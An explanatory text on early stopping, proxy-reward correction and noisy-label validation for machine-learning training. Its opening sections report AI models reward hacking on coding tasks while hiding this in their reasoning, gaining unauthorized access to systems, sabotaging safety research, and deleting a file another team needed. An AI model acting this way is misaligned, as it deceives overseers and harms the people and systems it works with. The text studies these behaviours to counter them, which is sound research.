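Reading a model's written reasoning does not always reveal reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks led to hacking in all four models tested. Instructions prohibiting hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. Under these instructions, the models' reasoning often hid or disguised what the code did.

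### Pauses and repairs at AI companies

Developers of the largest models have paused training and repaired rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or took unauthorized actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company paused some of its training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the temporary halt affected reinforcement learning and that OpenAI had already taken a similar step.

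Unlike in usual early stopping, the companies paused in response to dangerous behavior rather than a fall in measured performance, and they did not intend to keep the models at that level permanently. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. Deng and colleagues cite the company's August post as evidence that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace attempts to filter or fix them.

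Stopping too late can do more harm than lowering accuracy on the task. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, summarized by Particle News, a Claude model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers. Penalties based on an automatic classifier proved brittle, so Anthropic relied on several layers of monitoring and on closing loopholes. Describing reward hacking as acceptable in the model's instructions reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, but it did not improve the intended skill, since the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

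Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The low rates show that capable models need not cheat often in such tests, but not whether developers achieved this by stopping training sooner, correcting rewards or training against cheating afterwards.

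### Stopping, limiting divergence or correcting the reward

Early stopping is less useful when the model has learned little by then. If Wu and Tang had stopped training during the honest phase, their models would rarely have tampered with the tests but could have solved few of the problems. Giving Phi-4-mini easier problems was more useful, because the model could keep improving without returning to the exploit.

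A penalty on KL divergence is a common alternative to early stopping, but it may offer little extra benefit. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which gave the same true reward as stopping there. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

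A model can also adopt an exploit without diverging far from its starting point. If it initially uses an exploit in one response out of 10,000, using it every time requires a divergence of only $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, less than half of the 20 at which the true reward peaks in the earlier example. A limit on divergence strict enough to exclude the exploit could therefore also prevent much of the intended learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the direction of updates, keeping them close to those seen in training without hacking. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the models' performance.

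Correcting the reward has the greatest potential because it allows useful training to continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of collecting new judgments and retraining the reward model at regular intervals. If a run of total distance $d$ consists of $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final true reward is higher by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, four rounds would raise the true reward at $d = 12.2$ from 0 to about 6.8, whereas stopping at the best point with the original reward model gives only 1.8. This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test it.

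Corrections can also work within a single run. Wu and Tang scored how strongly a model's internal activations resembled a general notion of taking shortcuts, then reduced the reward for responses with above-average scores. This suppressed hacking more reliably than changing the activations while the model wrote its responses. But training against any detector can teach a model to evade it, and repairing a test environment removes only the loopholes engineers have found.

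Stopping is therefore more useful as a step toward fixing the reward than as a substitute for fixing it. Engineers can halt a run when hacking appears, return to a checkpoint from before it spread, correct the reward and continue. To notice the hacking in time, they need a check on the model's responses that is independent of the reward.

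## Choosing the stopping point without clean labels

Clean labels would show where to stop, but engineers who train on flawed data seldom have many of them. They can measure accuracy against noisy labels instead, or watch the training run for signs that the model has started to fit errors. Both approaches can work well against random errors, but they can't distinguish a mistake that annotators make consistently from a correct label.

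### Validation with noisy labels

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of $A$ on new examples, and the validation labels have symmetric errors at a rate of $\varepsilon$ over $K$ classes. When the model names the true class, it agrees with the label unless the label is wrong. When it names a wrong class, it can still agree by luck, because the label may be wrong in the same way. Its accuracy against the noisy labels is therefore

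$$A_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon(1-A)}{K-1} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right)A.$$

The factor in front of $A$ is positive when $\varepsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. Noisy accuracy then rises with true accuracy, so the same checkpoint is best by both measures, apart from sampling error.

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $K = 10$, the formula becomes $0.044 + 0.556A$. The MNIST network trained with 40% wrong labels peaked at a true accuracy of 96.5% and ended at 65.9%. Against equally noisy validation labels, it would score about 58.1% at the peak and 41.1% at the end. Even a perfect network would score only 60%, so the score is useful for ranking checkpoints but by itself is a poor measure of how accurate they are.

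Noisy labels also make the estimate less precise. To estimate an accuracy of 96.5% equally precisely, an engineer needs about 23 times as many examples when 40% of the labels are wrong as when they are all clean. With 80% wrong labels, an extra point of true accuracy raises the noisy accuracy by only a ninth of a point. The tests by Baygorrea and Gomes on MNIST fit this calculation. With up to 60% wrong labels, the checkpoint chosen using 500 noisy validation labels was at most 0.5 points less accurate than the best epoch. With 80% wrong labels, the gap was 3.8 points, and reducing it to 0.8 took 5,000 validation labels.

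Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that this guarantee holds only for symmetric errors. With any other kind of error, the model with the best noisy accuracy does not have the best true accuracy in some sets of candidate models.

The rule nevertheless did well in their experiments. They trained networks on ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions, and 36 of the 60 combinations had errors that were not symmetric. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement and returned to the best checkpoint. In 93% of the combinations, noisy validation did at least as well as clean validation or fell within the range of uncertainty. This criterion is lenient, because each result comes from only three runs. One combination met it even though accuracy averaged 53.9% with noisy validation and 75.1% with clean validation, because the results with noisy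 validation varied so widely.

Stopping by noisy validation labels gave higher accuracy than training to the end in 75% of the combinations. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric errors, training to the end was better with all six loss functions, and it also beat stopping by clean labels. This was probably because ten epochs of patience were too few in these runs, rather than because the validation labels were noisy.

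Toner and Storkey partly explain the good results by the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Suppose that 60% of the labels for some input are correct, 35% are one wrong class and 5% are another. A model with 60% true accuracy scores 50% against these labels if all its mistakes go to the common wrong class, but only 38% if they all go to the rare one. A model with 55% true accuracy would score 49% if all its mistakes went to the common wrong class, so selecting by noisy validation accuracy could favor it over a Model with 60% true accuracy whose mistakes go to the rare one.

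This problem disappears when noisy and true accuracy peak at the same epoch. Toner and Storkey proved that they do if the correct label is the most common one and all kinds of mistake become rarer until the same epoch and more frequent afterwards. In their neural networks, the different kinds of mistake reached their lowest points within a couple of epochs of one another, but this isn't guaranteed for other models. When they used noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree, with about 42% of the labels moved to the next class, its true accuracy was 18% below the best.

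### When noisy validation selects the wrong checkpoint

Now suppose 5% of the inputs belong to a subgroup that annotators always give the same wrong label, such as 3s with nearly closed loops, and all other labels are correct. Two checkpoints each get 95% of the remaining inputs right and differ only in how they classify the subgroup.

| Checkpoint | True accuracy | Accuracy against the noisy labels |
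|---|---|---|
| Gets the subgroup right | 95.25% | 90.25% |
| Copies the annotators' error | 90.25% | 95.25% |

Validation on noisy labels selects the checkpoint that reproduces the annotation error, and a larger validation set only makes this choice more certain. Validation would select that checkpoint even if the checkpoint also misclassified almost another 5% of all inputs, which would lower its true accuracy to about 85%.

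If only a share $q$ of the subgroup has the wrong label, copying the error changes noisy accuracy by $5(2q-1)$ percentage points and lowers true accuracy by 5 points. With $q = 0.4$, the checkpoint that copies the error scores one point lower on the noisy validation set, so the better checkpoint is selected. With $q = 0.6$, the copying checkpoint scores one point higher and is selected despite its lower true accuracy. As with the existence of a stopping window, the result depends on whether most labels in the subgroup are correct.

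Toner and Storkey found a similar threshold on MNIST. For some digits, they split the errors between two wrong digits, so the correct label stopped being the most common once each wrong digit received more than a third of the labels. Choosing the stopping point with noisy labels gave nearly the same results as choosing it with clean labels up to that threshold, but the results diverged immediately beyond it.

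### Label Wave

A validation set also takes examples away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave, which uses only the model's predictions on its training set:

1. After each epoch, record the class that the model predicts for every training example.
2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
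3. Average this count over the last $k$ epochs to smooth out chance variation.
4. Save the model whenever the average reaches a new low. End training after $p$ epochs without a new low, and keep the saved model.

For example, with $k = 1$ and $p = 3$, suppose the counts in successive epochs are 9,000, 5,000, 3,200, 3,600, 4,100 and 4,500. Training ends after the sixth count, and the engineer keeps the model from the third.

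At first, predictions settle as the model learns patterns that many examples share. When it starts to fit individual wrong labels, it also disturbs its predictions for similar examples with correct labels, so the count of changed predictions rises. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric errors, the model could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labeled training images consistently over eight epochs. The count falls again later, as the model memorizes each label. The rule looks for the first low point because the lowest count of the whole run may come after the model has memorized the errors.

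In the main tests, the checkpoint that Label Wave selected was always less than one percentage point below the best in the run. These tests covered several architectures and optimizers, as well as symmetric and image-dependent errors. The gap was below 0.2 points on three versions of CIFAR-10 labeled by crowd workers and 0.4 points on Clothing1M.

Label Wave also did better than validation on held-out noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric errors, it reached 81.6% test accuracy, compared with 80.3% with validation when Yuan and colleagues held out 5% of the training data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. Much of this advantage probably comes from training on more examples, since accuracy fell steadily as the held-out share grew.

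A stopping rule can pick nearly the best checkpoint in a run even when every checkpoint is poor. When 80% of the labels had errors that depended on the image, Label Wave reached 20.1% accuracy, and the best checkpoint reached 20.6%. When every whale was labeled as a fish, no stopping time recovered much of the lost accuracy. A small gap from the best checkpoint is therefore evidence that the rule stopped at about the right time, not that the model avoided fitting many of the errors.

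Label Wave detects when predictions become unstable, but a systematic error may not make them unstable. If a model learns within the first epochs to classify landed airplanes as automobiles, its predictions for them settle along with the others, and the number of predictions that change between epochs falls. If it learns the error later, the predicted class of each of these images may change once, which could slightly raise that number. But learning to classify a rare kind of image correctly would cause the same rise.

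Yuan and colleagues note that the rule may find no stopping point when there are very few label errors or when other techniques already prevent the model from fitting them, and that early stopping might not be necessary in such cases. That is reasonable if the errors are random. If they are systematic, the count may also fail to rise because the model learned the errors at the start, so a steady count does not show that the labels are good.

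### Four rules on the same training runs

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on the same MNIST runs, including one of their own based on statistical complexity. For a prediction with class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the complexity is

$$C = S \cdot D, \qquad S = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad D = \frac{K}{K-1}\sum_k\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2.$$

The entropy $S$ measures uncertainty and is largest when all classes are equally probable. The disequilibrium $D$ measures how far the probabilities are from equal. Their product, the complexity, is zero for a uniform guess and for complete certainty. With ten classes, it is highest when the largest probability is about 0.76. The rule selects the epoch where the complexity, averaged over the training set, is highest.

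The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch, averaged over ten runs with symmetric errors. The loss plateau rule stops when the training loss has fallen by less than 1% over five epochs.

| Rule | No errors | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train to the end | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Loss plateau | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
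| Complexity peak | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave, $k=1$, $p=3$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The complexity rule matched noisy validation and Label Wave with 20% and 40% wrong labels, but with 60% or more it stopped far too late, probably because it measures the model's confidence. With 80% wrong labels, a network that has learned the digits but not the individual errors should give the true digit a probability of only about 0.2. Its confidence approaches the level at which complexity peaks only once it memorizes labels. In these runs, complexity peaked around epoch 32, but test accuracy was best around epoch 3.

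Stopping only once the training loss leveled off was hardly better than not stopping at all, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorizes errors.

Label Wave's results depended on the smoothing window. With $k = 3$ and $p = 5$, it lost 3.0 points instead of 1.1 when 80% of the labels were wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes used clean labels to rank the settings. An engineer without clean labels couldn't do that, but could still choose a window of one epoch because it is the simplest option.

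Another test changed between 10% and 40% of the labels to the next digit up. The complexity rule typically stopped after the first epoch, because confidence rose quickly, and lost 4.7 points on average. Noisy validation lost 0.7 and Label Wave 0.9. A mislabeled 3 was always labeled 4, but nothing about an image of a 3 predicted whether it would be mislabeled, and most labels were still correct. The good results of noisy validation and Label Wave in this test therefore do not extend to a subgroup that annotators always mislabel.

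Such a subgroup would not produce a useful signal for the complexity rule either. A model that has learned a systematic error can be just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### Rules based on gradients

Another family of rules tests whether the training examples still agree on how to change the model. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, compare the size of the average gradient with the variation between examples. Let $g_k$ be the average gradient for weight $k$ over $M$ training examples, and let $v_k$ be its variance from one example to the next. If the true gradient over all possible data were zero, $g_k^2$ would still be about $v_k/M$ by chance. For a model with $D$ weights, the rule is to stop when

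$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{M\,g_k^2}{v_k} < 1.$$

At that point, the average gradient is no larger than chance would produce, so further steps would mostly fit the peculiarities of this training set. Each backward pass, the step that calculates the gradients, takes about 1.25 times as much computation when it also computes the variances.

The rule was most useful when data were scarce. Mahsereci and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize malignant cells from 200 examples. When they set aside 60 of these for validation, the validation loss kept falling, so it gave no stopping point. The gradient rule stopped training at a reasonable time, and the resulting model had a lower test loss than any checkpoint trained on the other 140 examples. On MNIST, where validation data were plentiful, the rule did as well as validation with small batches but stopped training slightly too early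 when each step used all the data. The researchers did not add label errors in these classification tests.

A systematic error would lead this rule to continue training. Suppose a weight affects only a mislabeled 5% of 10,000 examples, and its gradient is 1 on each of these and 0 on all others. The average gradient is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475, so the ratio in the formula is about 526. If the gradients of the same 500 examples were +1 or −1 at random, the ratio would be about 1. The rule averages over all weights, but this weight would count strongly in favor of continuing. Mahsereci and colleagues note that their criterion uses only variances and contains no information about the direction in which the training data shift the solution away from the true optimum. They call this direction fundamentally hard to know.

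Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, measure disagreement more directly. They compute the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two small batches of training examples and take the distance between them,

$$\mathcal{D}_{ij} = \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert_2,$$

which they call gradient disparity. A large distance means that an update based on one batch does little for the other, or even makes it worse. They average the distance over pairs from five batches, after rescaling the losses so that early and late epochs are comparable. Training stops once the average has risen in five epochs.

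The gradient disparity rule was tested with random labels on half of the examples and compared with ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten models and holds out a different tenth of the data for each. On MNIST, the two methods were practically tied at 97.3% accuracy. With only 1,280 images from CIFAR-100, gradient disparity reached 3.7% and cross-validation 1.6%, but both models were close to useless. The strongest argument for the rule is that it needs only one training run instead of ten and no held-out data.

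Some measures of agreement can give worse results than training without early stopping. In another MNIST test by Forouzesh and Thiran, again with 50% random labels, three competing rules ended with test errors between 29% and 36%, compared with 26% without early stopping and 18% with cross-validation.

Gradient disparity is also likely to miss a systematic error. In a batch of 128 examples, a 5% subgroup contributes about six on average, and 99.9% of batches contain at least one. These examples push the model in the same direction in every batch, so most of their effect cancels in the difference $g_i - g_j$. If the subgroup made up only 0.1% of the data, 88% of batches would contain none of it, and the disparity could rise as the model learned the error. But a rare subgroup with correct labels could also raise the disparity, and stopping would prevent the model from learning it.

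### Applying these rules to language models

The evidence for these rules comes mostly from image classifiers. Yuan and colleagues also tested Label Wave on text, but with a small network that sorted news articles into categories. The checkpoint Label Wave chose scored within 0.5 points of the best one.

Noisy validation should tolerate some kinds of error even better in language model tasks than in image classification. When a model writes a free-form answer, it is very unlikely to match a mistyped answer key by luck. The second term in the formula for noisy accuracy then vanishes, leaving $(1-\varepsilon)A$, which rises with true accuracy at any error rate below 100%. But if the key contains a wrong answer that models tend to give, a checkpoint that has learned the misconception scores higher on that problem than one that answers correctly, as with the mislabeled subgroup.

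In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, choosing the stopping point with the weaker model's own labels gave only about a third of the benefit of stopping at the best point. This may be because any mistake copied from the weaker model counts as correct under those labels.

An engineer could adapt Label Wave by sampling several answers to each prompt and counting how often the most common answer changes between checkpoints. But like Online Label Refinement, this rule could treat a growing misconception as successful learning. In single-pass pretraining, the count might never rise, because the model has little chance to memorize individual errors.

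### What a small clean set can show

No stopping rule that uses only the training inputs, their labels and the model can distinguish systematic errors from correct labels. For example, the postal services of two countries could collect identical images of digits with identical labels. Some of the images labeled 8 might be real 8s with one loop slightly open in the first country, but careless 3s that a clerk misread in the second. Training would proceed identically in both countries, so any such rule would select the same checkpoint, even though a model that reads these digits as 8s would be right only in the first.

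Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the training set. Prestopping uses a small clean validation set or a known error rate, and stopping rules for proxy rewards can use an assumed bound on the reward's error. A known error rate is the weakest of these because it does not identify which labels are wrong.

A clean validation set does not have to be large to measure overall accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy and 500 clean labels chosen at random, the standard error is

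$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{500}} = 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. This is enough to notice a large drop in accuracy but not to rank neighboring checkpoints that differ by half a point. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take 3,600 labels.

The same 500 labels contain only about 25 cases from a 5% subgroup. If a model gets half of the subgroup right, the standard error of its accuracy there is 10 points. But 25 cases can still be enough to choose between the two checkpoints in the earlier example, because all of them favor the checkpoint that gets the subgroup right. Suppose the checkpoints make independent mistakes on the other 475 examples and are equally accurate on average. They would differ in correctness on about 45 of these, and chance would typically give one of them a lead of 6 or 7, much smaller than the lead of 25 from the subgroup. If the subgroup made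 up only 1% of the inputs, its expected lead would be 5, which chance could easily hide.

Clean labels can also help repair a model. They did so when researchers retrained the final layer of the network that had learned to classify whales as fish, but the researchers did not test how few correct labels would be enough.

### Targeted audits

Engineers can learn more from a fixed number of clean labels by choosing which examples to check. When they compare two checkpoints, only the examples on which the predictions differ can affect the choice. In the example with a 5% subgroup, the checkpoints would disagree on about 14% of inputs, and more than a third of those disagreements would fall in the subgroup. If engineers checked 100 of the disagreements, the better checkpoint would have an expected lead of about 36 correct predictions, compared with a typical chance difference of 8. This is stronger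 evidence than 500 randomly chosen labels would give.

Noisy validation or Label Wave could supply the shortlist of checkpoints for such an audit. The shortlist should also include some much earlier checkpoints, because the later ones may all have learned the same error. If every checkpoint in the run has learned it, their predictions on the subgroup will agree and the audit will miss the error.

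Checking the labels that differ from a model's predictions has the same weakness. It works well for typing mistakes but misses errors that the model has learned. Among the leather jackets from Clothing1M, an auditor who checked only those labels would have examined the few correctly labeled jackets and missed the mislabeled ones.

An alternative is to group the inputs by similarity and check a fixed number from each group, whatever the model predicts. With 20 groups and 25 labels checked in each, a group that makes up 0.5% of the data gets as many checks as any other, whereas a random sample of 500 would contain only two or three of its members. If 60% of a group's labels are wrong, checking 25 of them has about an 85% chance of finding that most are wrong.

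Rare groups are overrepresented in this kind of sample, so engineers have to weight the results to estimate overall accuracy:

$$A = \sum_g w_g A_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of all inputs in group $g$ and $A_g$ the measured accuracy there. The method also depends on the grouping. If 3s with nearly closed loops end up in a large group with ordinary 3s, their wrong labels will look like a few scattered mistakes.

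### Auditors who share the annotators' bias

A second clerk trained by the first may also read a 3 with a nearly closed loop as an 8, and the supposedly clean validation set would then contain the same systematic error as the training set. If auditors repeat the error on 40% of the subgroup, the better checkpoint's advantage shrinks from 5 points to 1. Of 25 audited cases, about 15 would favor it and 10 would favor the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If auditors repeat the error more than half of the time, the audit favors the worse checkpoint.

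Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. In CIFAR-10N, a majority vote among three crowd workers cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 6% of the labels would have stayed wrong, even with three-way ties settled at random. Workers evidently tended to make mistakes on the same images, and a vote among similar people helps least on those images. High agreement between auditors is therefore not enough to show that their labels are correct.

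The same problem arises when engineers use one language model to check labels for another. Both have probably learned from much of the same text and may share its misconceptions. Inspecting samples by hand, as Zhu and Kang did, can catch some of these shared mistakes.

Auditors are more likely to catch a shared mistake if they use evidence the original annotators did not have. A postal service could compare a disputed digit with the town written on the same envelope, or find out whether the letter reached its destination. To decide whether a product is an ankle boot or a safety shoe, a marketplace could check the manufacturer's safety certificate instead of asking another seller. These checks take more work than a second look at the same image, so it makes sense to reserve them for groups where a consistent error would do the most harm.
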